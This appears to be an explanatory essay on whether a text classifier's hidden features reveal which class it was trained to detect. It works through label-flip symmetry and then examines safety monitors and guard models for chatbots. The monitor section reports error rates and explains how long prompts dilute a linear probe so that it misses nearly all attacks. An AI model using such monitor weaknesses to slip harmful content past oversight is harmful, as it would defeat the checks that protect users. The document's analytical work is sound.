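# Whether a classifier's internal features show if it was trained to detect a property or its opposite

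## What a classifier is made of and what "direction" can mean

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Mail services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and websites use them to find comments that break their rules. Most text classifiers today are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using constants (the weights) set by training on examples. Anyone with a copy of such a network can inspect every number it computes while classifying a text. An auditor, meaning someone who has to check a classifier they didn't build, may want to use that access to find out whether the developers trained the network to detect some property or to detect its absence.

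It is difficult to tell whether a classifier was trained to detect a property (P) or its opposite (not-P) because both tasks require the same distinction. For example, if P is "this text is harassment" and not-P is "this text is acceptable", a classifier that detects harassment and one that detects acceptable comments have to separate the same two groups of comments. The distinction alone doesn't determine the direction of the objective, which is whether training treated P or not-P as the thing to detect.

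OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation of a free screening service for text and images, defines harassment as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". The service returns a harassment score between 0 and 1 for each text, and higher scores mean more confidence. The classifier in the running example screens reader comments on a news site for harassment only, and it also returns one score.

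### One comment's way through the classifier

Suppose a reader posts "You are pathetic, stop writing here." The program first splits the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The layers of the network then recompute these lists one after another, each layer working from the output of the layer before. An activation is the value that one unit of the network produces for one input. In the news-topic classifier that Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, took as their example, the activations for a single token at one layer form a list of 768 numbers. The harassment classifier could well be the same size. Near the end the network condenses the token lists into one list for the whole comment, and the values in that list, the last ones before the final layer, are the hidden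 features that matter most here. (The term covers the values in earlier layers too.)

The final layer is the readout. It multiplies each hidden feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more constant, the bias:

s = w·h + b

Here h is the list of hidden features, w the list of weights, b the bias and s the score. With three hidden features instead of 768, the comment might have h = (2.0, 0.5, −1.0). If w = (1.5, −1.0, −0.5) and b = −1.0, then s = 3.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 2.0. Many classifiers pass this score through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1 without changing how comments rank. A score of 2.0 becomes about 0.88, which people usually read as a probability. The news-topic classifier has four classes, computes a score for each and picks the highest. With two classes, one score is enough because only the difference between the two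 scores would matter.

Geometrically, each comment is a point in a space with one dimension per hidden feature, and w is an arrow in it. Comments further along the arrow get higher scores. Reversing the arrow reverses the order of the scores, but the arrow stays on the same line. An axis is a line along which P and not-P separate, without either end marked as positive.

So far, the network has only scored the comment. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, splits classification into a statistical problem (what is the chance of rain?) and a decision problem (should I take an umbrella?). The network handles the statistical problem, while the wrapper, the code around the classifier, handles the decision by comparing the score with a threshold and triggering an action. On the news site, the threshold is 0.5 and the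 action is to block, so the comment, which scored 0.88, never appears.

Much of what users experience depends on the threshold. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, ran Detoxify, an open classifier for toxic language, on 1.25 million news comments. At a threshold of 0.6, it flagged 3.8% of them and caught 35% of those that human raters had called toxic. When they let it flag 7.6%, it caught 54%, and the share of non-toxic comments it wrongly flagged rose from 1.2% to 3.8%. A filter can also choose among more than two actions. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter for prompts to Bangla-language chatbots that refuses a prompt when the unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it to review when the classifier is too uncertain, and otherwise allows it. A second profile lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35 to catch more unsafe prompts.

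The weights come from training on labelled examples, and people usually supply the labels. In the news comments that Yue and Vance used, a comment counts as toxic when at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic. The developers write the two classes as 1 and 0 and run each comment through the network. They then compute the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class. If the example comment scores 0.88, the loss is 0.13 when its label is 1 and 2.13 when its label is 0. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. Training uses the gradient to move every weight, in the readout and the earlier layers, a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

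### Four things "trained to detect harassment" can mean

A developer who calls the finished program a harassment detector could mean any of four things. Usually all four are true at once, so one phrase is enough in everyday speech, but an auditor needs to distinguish them.

The label coding is the choice of which class to write as 1 and which as 0, a clerical step that people often take while merging files. *BengaliSent140* (2026) combines Bengali text datasets with labels such as hate, abusive, toxic, cyberbullying and neutral, and maps the hostile labels to 1 and the rest to 0. People commonly give the 1 to the class they worry about, but they don't have to. scikit-learn's *load_breast_cancer* loads a popular teaching dataset of 569 samples in which malignant is 0 and benign is 1. mlr3's *TaskClassif breast cancer*, from a library for the R language, sets "malignant" as the positive class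 in a related dataset. This difference in coding would be weak evidence that the two groups of programmers want to detect different things.

The polarity of the output is whether a high score in the finished classifier goes with P or with not-P. Ordinary training makes it follow the label coding. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* documents a model that amounts to a readout with no network in front of it. In a two-class problem, the model's score belongs to the second class on its list, which under 0/1 coding is the class written as 1, and a score above zero predicts that class. In one of the model's modes, the weights correspond to outcome 1 and the same weights with a minus sign correspond to outcome 0. A model fitted to the breast cancer data, which codes healthy tissue as 1, therefore gives high scores to healthy tissue. A programmer can later reverse the polarity without changing the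 training labels, for example by flipping the sign of the readout to turn a harassment score into a "civility score".

Training can also favour one class over the other, regardless of which class is labelled 1. For example, developers can multiply the loss on harassing comments by ten, so that a missed insult changes the model's weights ten times as much as a false alarm. scikit-learn's logistic model has a setting for this, including a "balanced" mode that weights each class inversely to its frequency. If 7.6% of the training comments were harassment, the share of toxic comments in Yue and Vance's data, the balanced mode would give each harassing comment a weight of about 6.6 and each acceptable one about 0.54, a ratio of 12 to 1. The harassing comments would keep the larger weight if the 0s and 1s were swapped.

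The other way is to train on one class alone. scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection* describes methods that learn the outline of a set of normal examples and then mark whatever falls outside it. A news site could fit such an outline to a million acceptable comments and treat any comment outside it as suspect. The word "detect" is awkward here, because all the training is on acceptable text but the purpose is to catch the rest. In scikit-learn's current convention, the output is 1 for normal items and −1 for outliers, and outliers have negative scores. An older edition of the guide used 0 for normal items and 1 for outliers, so the class with the higher number has changed even though the tools' purpose has not.

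The last of the four is what people use the score for. OpenAI advises its customers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policies and not as automatic blocking decisions. It lists filtering content, routing a request to review and intervening with accounts as possible responses. Each of these requires code, which can reverse the score's direction again. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation* documents a wrapper around this same service whose main output, "valid", is false when OpenAI flags the text or the highest harm score exceeds a threshold, so a high harm score produces a "false". The choice of threshold also depends on which class is of interest. scikit-learn's guide warns that its tuning metrics assume a class of interest by default, and gives an example where that class is coded 0 and the programmer has to declare it.

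The four can conflict in the harassment classifier. Suppose the developers inherit a dataset that codes acceptable comments as 1 and harassment as 0, and they keep that coding. After ordinary training a high score means "acceptable", so the insulting comment scores perhaps 0.12 instead of 0.88. The developers worry mainly about missed harassment, so they weight those errors ten times as heavily in training. Their wrapper blocks every comment that scores below 0.5. This classifier was trained to detect harassment if we go by its error weighting and use, but not if we go by its coding and polarity. Readers of the site would see no difference, because the comment is blocked either way.

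The table sets this version (B) beside three others.

| Version | Class coded 1 | A high score means | Class that training favoured | What the wrapper does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harassment | harassment | neither | blocks high scores |
| B | acceptable | acceptable | harassment, through error costs | blocks low scores |
| C | harassment | acceptable, after a programmer reversed the sign | neither | moves high scores to the top of the page |
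| D | none, since there is only one class | acceptable | acceptable, the only class in the data | sends low scores to a moderator |

Version C is a civility ranker that began as a harassment detector. If the site later connects the same network to a blocking rule, its use changes again while its weights stay the same. If whoever writes that rule assumes the usual polarity, where a high score means harassment, the site will block its most polite readers.

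### The auditor's task

The auditor receives the network, and perhaps also the training data or records such as the training code and the wrapper. The auditor must then determine four things separately: how the developers coded the labels, whether a higher score indicates the property or its opposite, which class the training favoured, and what people do with the result.

Only the polarity is a fact about the network itself. The trained weights determine whether a harassing comment scores higher or lower than an acceptable one, though the auditor must still supply the comments and a definition of harassment, and specify where she reads the score. If the programmer in version C reversed the sign inside the last layer, the reversal is part of the network. If he wrote "one minus the score" in the surrounding code, it is part of the wrapper, and an auditor who received only the network would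 find the opposite polarity from the one the site's staff see.

The label coding, the favoured class and the direction of the objective are all facts about how the network was trained. The direction of the objective depends on what training treated as its target. Such facts may or may not leave a trace in the finished network. Here there is a particular reason to doubt that they do, because reversing the labels and the sign of the readout together leaves the training of the hidden features unchanged.

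How a classifier is used depends on the wrapper and the people who run it. One classifier can have several uses at once. Thousands of customers can call the same moderation service, and one may block content that another only counts. The network can also change while its use stays the same. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration over time.

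An auditor can measure the polarity from the network and read the threshold and the action from the wrapper's code. To find the coding and the error penalties, she needs the labelled data and the training code, with some assurance that they belong to this network and not to an earlier version. Without them, she has to infer what she can from the weights and activations.

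## Why opposite labels can produce the same hidden features

Suppose two developers, Anna and Ben, train the harassment classifier on the same comments. Anna labels harassment 1 and acceptable text 0, and Ben does the opposite. If Ben also starts with Anna's initial readout weights with every sign reversed, the two networks learn exactly the same hidden features and differ only in the sign of the readout. This label-flip symmetry follows from a few lines of calculus.

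### The gradient at the hidden features

Write the readout's score for a comment x as f(x) = w·h(x) + b and the resulting probability as p = sigmoid(f), sigmoid being another name for the logistic function. For a label y of 1 or 0, the logistic loss is

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The derivative of this loss with respect to the score is p − y, the gap between the probability and the label. A small change in h changes the score in proportion to w, so the gradient of the loss at the hidden features is

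g = (p − y) w

The earlier layers learn from the labels only through g. Backpropagation, which computes the gradient backwards from the output, finds the gradient for an earlier weight by multiplying g by factors that depend on the comment and the earlier layers. Those factors include neither y nor w. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, derive the same expression for two companies that train one network together. The company with the labels sends g back to the company with the customer data.

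Replacing y with 1 − y, w with −w and b with −b changes the score from f to −f. Since sigmoid(−f) = 1 − sigmoid(f), the probability changes from p to 1 − p. The gap between probability and label becomes (1 − p) − (1 − y) = −(p − y). The gradient at the hidden features is therefore −(p − y) × (−w) = (p − y)w, the same as before.

For example, suppose a harassing comment has h = (2, 1) and Anna's readout starts at w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = 0. The score is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, so p is 0.750. Anna's label is 1, so the gap is −0.250 and the gradient is (−0.200, 0.125). Ben's readout starts at (−0.8, 0.5), so his score is −1.1 and his p is 0.250. His label is 0, so the gap is 0.250 and the gradient is again (−0.200, 0.125). The last column of the table shows the result if Ben starts with Anna's readout instead of its reverse.

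| | Anna | Ben, reversed readout | Ben, Anna's readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting weights w | (0.8, −0.5) | (−0.8, 0.5) | (0.8, −0.5) |
| Score f | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| Probability p | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Loss | 0.287 | 0.287 | 1.387 |
| Gradient at the hidden features | (−0.200, 0.125) | (−0.200, 0.125) | (0.600, −0.375) |
| Gradient at w | (−0.499, −0.250) | (0.499, 0.250) | (1.501, 0.750) |

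The readout's gradient, (p − y)h, does change sign under the flip. With a step size of 0.1, Anna's weights move to (0.850, −0.475) and her bias to 0.025. Ben's weights move to (−0.850, 0.475) and his bias to −0.025. The two readouts are still negatives of each other after the step, and the earlier layers have moved identically, so the same argument applies to every later step.

### From one pair of networks to every random start

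A random number generator picks the starting values, and a number called the seed fixes which values come out, so two developers don't normally start with mirrored readouts. But the usual distributions for a starting readout are symmetric about zero, such as a bell curve centred on zero or an even spread between −0.05 and 0.05. This makes any (w, b) as likely as (−w, −b). Each possible start under one label coding therefore has an equally likely start under the opposite coding that leads to the same hidden features. Over many seeds, the hidden features have the same distribution under either coding.

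Suppose an auditor has a test that uses only hidden features. For 70% of networks trained like Anna's, it correctly indicates that harassment was the class coded 1. Networks trained like Ben's have the same distribution of hidden features, so the test incorrectly gives the same result for 70% of them and is right for only 30%. If both codings are equally common, the test is right 50% of the time overall, the same as guessing at random.

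A cleverer test would not help, because the argument covers anything the auditor can compute from the hidden layers, including their activations on comments she chooses and the output of any probe (a small classifier trained on hidden features) that she fits to them. It also covers checkpoints, the copies of the network that developers save during training, as long as she sees only the layers before the readout. Examining a thousand networks trained from independent seeds would not help her either.

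She may still guess correctly more than half the time, because people usually label the worrying class 1. But she could make that guess without examining the network, and the hidden features give her no reason to be more or less confident in it.

A particular network could still have come out differently under the other coding. If Ben reuses Anna's seed and changes only the labels, he gets the last column of the table, and his hidden features will generally differ from hers. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) draws a related distinction between a symmetric training procedure and a symmetric network. Its example is a fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Rotating an input can change such a network's output. But if the starting weights are drawn from a bell curve, training on data that has all been rotated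 the same way produces correspondingly rotated networks with the same probabilities as before.

### Seeing the whole network

An auditor who can also see the readout seems much better placed to tell which class was coded 1, since ordinary training gives that class high scores. If she runs a few insults through the network and they score high, she can conclude that harassment was coded 1, provided nobody has reversed the sign of the readout since training ended.

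The symmetry gives a stronger result if someone may have reversed the readout's sign after training. Let θ stand for all the weights before the readout. When Anna's run ends at (θ, w, b), Ben's run from the mirrored start ends at (θ, −w, −b). If Ben then reverses the sign of his readout, he has (θ, w, b), which is exactly Anna's network. The two starts are equally likely, so training with harassment as 1 produces the same distribution of complete networks as training with acceptable text as 1 and then reversing the readout. No analysis of the weights can therefore tell which procedure was used, even with unlimited computing power.

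Version C in the earlier table, the civility ranker that began as a harassment detector, is an example. Another team could have labeled acceptable text as 1 from the start and reversed nothing. An auditor given either network can establish that high scores mean acceptable text, but she needs evidence from outside the network to find out which team built it.

A network can therefore use the same hidden features to compute either f or −f, even though the two functions disagree about every comment with a score other than zero. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) find other mismatches between features and function. They measured the geometry of a network's hidden features by how similar its responses to different inputs are. In small networks trained on a simple logic problem, these geometries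 could be nearly uncorrelated between networks computing exactly the same function and highly correlated between networks computing different functions. They also show that, under certain conditions, choosing the version of a network with the smallest weights leaves only one possible geometry. Choosing the smallest weights cannot recover the label coding, however, because w and −w are equally large.

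### Two outputs, other optimisers and fixed readouts

Many classifiers have a separate output for each class and apply the softmax function, which turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Let w₁ and w₀ be the rows of weights for the two outputs, and p the probability of the class coded 1. The gradient at the hidden features is then (p − y)(w₁ − w₀), so w₁ − w₀ takes the place of w. With w₁ = (0.5, −0.1), w₀ = (−0.3, 0.4) and no biases, the difference is (0.8, −0.5), and the example comment produces the same numbers as before. Ben now has to swap the two rows instead of reversing signs. The starting values don't need to be symmetric about zero, as long as the two rows are interchangeable, which they are when the generator draws both in the same way.

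*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (Mohan, 2026) comes close to stating this version of the result, in a method for keeping data private. A dataset's owner wants to train a classifier on a rented server without revealing what the classes are. The owner shuffles the class numbers, reorders the last layer's rows to match, has the server train the network with ordinary gradient descent or Adam (a popular training method), and then restores the original order. Mohan asserts without proof that the server "cannot determine the true label semantics".

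The softmax argument supports that claim only if nothing else distinguishes the classes. If 7.6% of the examples carry one label and the server's operator knows the task is to find harassment, he can guess what the rare label means. Mohan's method also multiplies hidden units by secret positive factors and undoes this at the end. Gradient descent does not generally take equivalent steps after such a rescaling, so the label-flip argument does not cover that part of the method.

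Adam keeps Anna's and Ben's weights opposite as long as their gradients are opposite. For each weight, it keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and sets the step by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. Flipping the sign of every gradient flips the sign of the first average but leaves the second unchanged, so the step reverses. On its first step, Adam moves each weight by almost exactly the step size, whatever the size of the gradient. With a step size of 0.001, Anna's weights go to (0.801, −0.499) and Ben's to (−0.801, 0.499). Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, also keeps opposite weights opposite. A decay of 1% takes 0.8 to 0.792 and −0.8 to −0.792.

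Some theoretical models use a fixed readout instead of a random one, setting half of its weights to +1 and half to −1 and never training them. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses such a network, with the weights scaled to +1/m and −1/m for two groups of m units and the labels written as +1 and −1. Training changes only the weights coming into the units, and each update contains the product of the unit's readout sign and the example's label. If every label changes sign, a unit in the plus group receives the update that an identical unit in the minus group would receive under the original labels. Both groups' incoming weights start from the same bell curve, so swapping the groups' roles leaves the distribution of the trained units unchanged.

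An auditor who sees those units in no particular order learns nothing about the coding, but if she knows which half has the +1, she can work it out from which comments activate that half. The swap applies only when every label changes. The paper is about training sets in which some labels are wrong, and those errors do change the features. The network first fits the correctly labelled examples and later memorises features peculiar to the wrong ones.

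### Support from work on symmetric training

The derivation is elementary, and it is an instance of a property that theorists call equivariance. A training procedure is equivariant under some change to the data if making that change before training has the same effect as making a matching change to the trained network. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove that three conditions are enough:

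- Some change to the weights compensates for the change to the data.
- An update from the changed weights on the changed data gives the changed version of the original update.
- The distribution of starting weights stays the same under the change.

They call these conditions "natural and almost necessary" and prove the theorem step by step, as above. They applied it to inputs, using rotations to show that, on one task, a fully connected network needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the input's dimension, while a convolutional network (one that applies the same weights at every position of an input) needs only a constant number. The theorem carries over to labels if the change to the data is swapping 0 and 1 and the compensating change is reversing the readout. The logistic loss meets the first two conditions, and a symmetric start meets the third.

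In their comparison of training methods, plain gradient descent is equivariant under every rotation, but Adam is equivariant only under sign reversals and reorderings of the coordinates. Results that rely on other rotations can therefore hold for gradient descent but fail for Adam. The label-flip result holds for both because flipping the labels requires only a sign reversal or, with two outputs, a reordering.

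Other papers have used the same reasoning for different purposes. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) proves that the distribution of a network's first-layer weights stays symmetric after any number of training steps. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) studies whether networks can learn to recognize when two things are identical, and shows that training on transformed data gives the same distribution of results when the number of steps is fixed in advance. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) cites such a symmetry as a reason for a measure of similarity between two networks' hidden features to ignore rotations.

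The closest parallel to the auditor's difficulty comes from *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025), which studies networks whose outputs rotate when their inputs do. If the loss ignores orientation, an example produces the same gradient update however it is rotated, so the network learns the same solution from upright examples as from randomly rotated ones. The trained weights therefore don't record how the training examples were oriented.

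### What the result assumes

Real training code can break the symmetry in several places, some of them easy to overlook. The result needs the following:

- The labels affect the hidden features only through the loss on the final score. A second loss attached to an earlier layer would need a symmetry of its own.
- The loss treats the classes alike, or any extra weight stays with the comments and does not follow the number 1. Multiplying the loss on harassment by ten under both codings is compatible with the result.
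- The starting readout is symmetric about zero, whatever the values of the earlier layers. Those layers may come from a pretrained language model if the readout on top is new.
- The training method treats positive and negative values alike and starts with empty running averages.
- The order of the examples doesn't depend on the coding. If a program loads all the 0s before all the 1s and never shuffles them, Anna's network sees harassment last and Ben's sees it first.
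- The rule for ending training doesn't depend on the coding either.
- The auditor doesn't know the starting readout.

*Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) lists similar conditions for a related symmetry, the reordering of hidden units. Adam's averages must start at zero, interchangeable weights must share the same settings, and the stopping rule must be symmetric. The paper also warns about dropout, a technique that switches off some units during training. If the same units stay off throughout, only reorderings that preserve that pattern remain symmetries. This doesn't affect reversing the sign of the whole readout, but swapping the two groups of a fixed readout remains a symmetry only if the pattern is the same in both groups.

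The stopping rule is probably the most likely of these to make the two classifiers differ. Developers often stop training when a score on held-out examples no longer improves. Accuracy is the same whichever class is coded 1, but the F1 score usually treats the class coded 1 as the class of interest. It combines the share of flagged items that belong to that class with the share of that class that the classifier catches. If Anna and Ben both used F1, Anna would be measuring success on harassment and Ben on acceptable text, so they could stop at different steps.

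The mirror image also depends on the starting bias. A developer who knows that 7.6% of comments are harassment might start the bias at −2.5, so that before training the average comment gets a probability near 7.6%. If Ben follows the same reasoning for acceptable text, he starts at +2.5, and the mirror image holds. It would break only if a developer kept −2.5 under both codings.

### When the auditor knows the starting readout

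The last column of the table shows the gradient without a mirrored start. With Anna's readout, (0.8, −0.5), and label 0, the gradient is (0.600, −0.375). This has the opposite sign from Anna's gradient and is three times as large. The size differs because this starting readout happened to lean towards 1 for this comment. Since g = (p − y)w and p lies between 0 and 1, the gradient points along w when the label is 0 and against w when it is 1, so anyone who knows w and g can work out the label.

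An auditor rarely sees individual gradients, but she may have the training script and its seed. If so, she can recreate the starting weights, train one network with harassment as 1 and another with acceptable text as 1, and compare their hidden layers with those of the network she received. If the training is reproducible, one of them should match. The check still works if someone reversed the readout after training, because it compares only the hidden layers. But she has to trust the record of the starting weights. If someone gave her Ben's starting readout with all its signs reversed, his hidden layers would exactly match those of a network trained from that record on Anna's labels.

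In the two-company setup that Li, Sun and colleagues studied, the company with the customer data receives a gradient for each customer but never sees the other company's part of the network, which includes the readout. Gradients point in broadly the same direction for customers with the same label and in broadly opposite directions for customers with different labels, so the company can sort its customers into two groups. To tell which group bought the product, it needs outside knowledge, for example that buyers are the minority. In tests on advertising data, one known buyer's gradient was enough to identify the rest perfectly. Gradient length alone also worked well because buyers are harder to predict, scoring above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

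All of these attacks recover who bought the product. They would work just as well if the other company labeled buyers 0 and started from the mirrored readout, since every gradient would be the same. The auditor of the harassment classifier can already tell insults from polite comments by reading them. She doesn't know which number the developers assigned to each, and she can't learn it from the gradients unless she knows the readout. An attacker who knows the weights can recover the labels. Li, Sun and colleagues cite 2020 work by Zhao and others, who extracted them from the directions of the gradients in the last layer.

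Knowing the initial weights doesn't help identify which coding was used if the readout started at exactly zero. Negating zero leaves it unchanged, so Anna and Ben would start from identical networks. On the first step, the hidden features receive no gradient, and the two readouts move away from zero in opposite directions. The hidden features then develop identically, so an auditor who retrained the classifier under both codings would get the original hidden features each time.

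## Where the direction is stored in monitors and content filters

Anna and Ben each trained a whole network, so one training run produced both the hidden features and the readout. Developers of newer classifiers often start with an already trained language model and add a small readout, fine-tune the model, or just give it a written instruction. The part that determines what a high score or a "yes" means depends on the kind of system, so an auditor has to know which part to ask for.

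### Activation monitors

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads the hidden features of a language model, its host, while the host processes text. If the news site ran a chatbot, it could use a monitor to screen readers' messages for harassment. Monitors add little computation because the host has already computed the features. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a monitor reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

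The host is fully trained before the monitor is built, and training the monitor changes only the monitor's own weights. An auditor who receives only the host therefore sees the same weights whether the developers trained a monitor to detect harassment, trained one to detect acceptable text, or never trained one. The host's hidden features may well separate the two kinds of text, but they contain no information about the monitor's direction.

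The simplest monitor is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Write zᵢ = +1 for an example in the class coded 1 and zᵢ = −1 for one in the other class. Training then looks for the w and b that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−zᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ|w|²

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Reversing the labels changes the sign of every zᵢ, and replacing (w, b) with (−w, −b) cancels that change. The penalty stays the same because |−w|² = |w|². Any monitor thus has the same loss under the original labels as its negative has under the reversed ones. As long as the data contain both classes, this loss has a single lowest point, so reversing the labels moves the solution from (w, b) to exactly (−w, −b).

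For example, suppose the host produces one hidden feature, with a value of 2 for an insult and 0 for a polite message, and λ is 0.25. If the insult is coded 1, the solution is w = 1.04 and b = −1.04, and the classifier gives the insult a 0.74 probability of being a 1. If the polite message is coded 1, the solution is w = −1.04 and b = 1.04, and that probability is 0.26. Anna and Ben needed mirrored starting weights to get mirrored networks, but here the starting weights make no difference, provided training runs until it reaches the lowest point.

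As with a complete network, an auditor can run a few insults through the monitor to see whether they raise or lower its score, but the weights don't show whether someone reversed the sign after training.

### Production monitors that treat the classes differently

Anthropic's monitor for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks for exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues code an exchange as 1 if it contains harmful content that calls for a refusal. In the experiments where they compared designs, the labels were scores from another classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. A monitor trained this way inherits its direction from the other classifier, so an auditor would have to trace the labels back one more step. (Labels straight from Anthropic's synthetic data worked about equally well.)

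Each label covers a whole exchange, but the monitor has to score the text token by token as the host generates it. A harmful exchange can have a harmless opening, and ordinary training would penalise the monitor for giving that opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give the most weight in the loss to the positions with the highest harm scores. The weight at each position is proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ.

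This weighting breaks the exact mirror image. Suppose three positions in a harmless exchange have scores of −2, 0 and 2, and τ is 1. Their weights are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, and the loss is 1.93, mostly from the false alarm at the last position. If we reverse the labels and the monitor's signs, the scores become 2, 0 and −2 and the weights become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The false alarm now has little weight, so the loss falls to 0.23. A developer who coded harmless exchanges as 1 could restore the mirror image by changing the weighting to exp(−s/τ). The asymmetry therefore depends on which class should trigger a refusal, whichever number that class is given. Any trace of it is in the monitor's learned weights, and Claude's features are the same either way.

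The monitor is one part of a larger system. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined the two scores as

s = 0.55 × monitor + 0.45 × classifier

The formula works only if the monitor and the classifier have the same polarity. If the monitor gives a message a score of 3 and the classifier gives it 2, the result is 2.55. A monitor with the opposite polarity would give the same message −3, and the result would be −0.75. The system would then treat the message as harmless, even though both parts had classified it as harmful. An auditor who receives only one of the parts also needs the formula.

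Anthropic tested the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without letting it block anything. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. This figure includes correct and incorrect flags, so it is an upper limit on the share of traffic the system would have wrongly refused. It does not measure how many harmful queries the system missed.

Google has published more detailed error rates in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained monitors to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests should score above zero and harmless prompts below it. The findings informed the monitors Google has since deployed in Gemini.

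The table compares two of their monitors with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to do the same job. The linear monitor averages its scores over all tokens. The selected monitor computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, legitimate security questions | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
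|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear monitor | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Selected monitor | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The linear monitor misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens dilute the average. Taking the highest window score solves this but makes the design asymmetric. Suppose three windows score −2, −1 and 3. The highest score is 3, so the monitor flags the prompt. Reversing the signs to detect harmless text gives 2, 1 and −3. The highest score is now 2, so the reversed monitor accepts the same prompt because of its first window. To mirror the original, it has to take the lowest score, which is −3.

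A maximum in the code is therefore good evidence that the designers wanted to detect attacks. They expected a single passage to be enough to make a prompt an attack, but wouldn't have expected a single harmless passage to make a long prompt harmless. If they had coded harmless prompts as 1, they would have needed a minimum, and the auditor could draw the same conclusion.

But the weights given to different errors can mislead an auditor. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold after training by minimising a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They weighted false alarms more heavily because attacks are rare, but an auditor who took the larger weight as a sign of the monitor's purpose would wrongly conclude that Google wanted to detect harmless prompts. They also trained each design from 100 random starts and kept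 the one with the lowest weighted error on held-out data.

### A monitor made from a list of features

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, build a monitor without fitting any weights by gradient descent. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites hidden features as a longer list of mostly inactive ones. For each feature on that list, they compare its activation on samples labelled unsafe and safe:

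score = (mean on unsafe − mean on safe) / (standard deviation on unsafe + standard deviation on safe)

A feature that averages 3.0 on unsafe text and 0.5 on safe text, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5, has a score of 1.25. The monitor uses only the features with the highest scores, typically 32. As a language model writes, the monitor multiplies each feature's activation by its score, adds the products and stops the text if the total exceeds a threshold.

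The labelled samples determine whether this monitor detects unsafe or safe text. Swapping the labels would change the feature's score from 1.25 to −1.25, and the feature would drop off the list. The new list would contain the 32 features most characteristic of safe text, which are generally different. The direction is therefore stored in the choice of features as well as in a sign, and an auditor with the list could read the features' descriptions to see what kind of text activates them.

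The hidden features came from Qwen3Guard, which its developers had already trained to recognise unsafe text. Fang and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model without that training. Using features from a middle or late layer, the method detected unsafe text with F1 scores between about 80 and 85 out of 100 on three test sets. Flagging everything would score 67 if half of the items were unsafe, so these results are good but less impressive than they first appear. They suggest that a host can separate safe from unsafe text without being trained as a filter. Finding that separation in a host is therefore poor evidence that it was meant to be a filter.

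### Guard models and their label words

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or answers, usually with a word. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, labels a text safe or unsafe and lists the categories that an unsafe text violates. Fine-tuning for this kind of task means showing the model many texts with their correct labels and adjusting its weights to make those labels more probable.

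A language model's readout has one row of weights for each token it can write. If "safe" and "unsafe" begin with different tokens, the model's preference between them depends on the difference between two rows, as in a classifier with two outputs. But the rows are not interchangeable at the start of fine-tuning, because the model has already learned from ordinary text to associate "unsafe" with danger. Ben would have to train against that association to make his guard model answer "safe" to insults, while Anna's training would agree with it. The label-flip symmetry therefore doesn't cover a swap of label words, and the two models' hidden features could in principle differ.

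Even so, an auditor can't rely on the meaning of the output words alone. NVIDIA's documentation for Guardrails, its software for adding filters to chatbots, includes a prompt that lists forbidden content such as abusive language and then asks, "Should the user message be blocked (Yes or No)?" *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) reproduces a prompt with a very similar list that asks, "Does the user message comply with company policy?" Given the message "You are pathetic, stop writing here", a model that follows its prompt correctly outputs "yes" with the first prompt and "no" with the second. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so the question in the prompt determines which answer means harassment.

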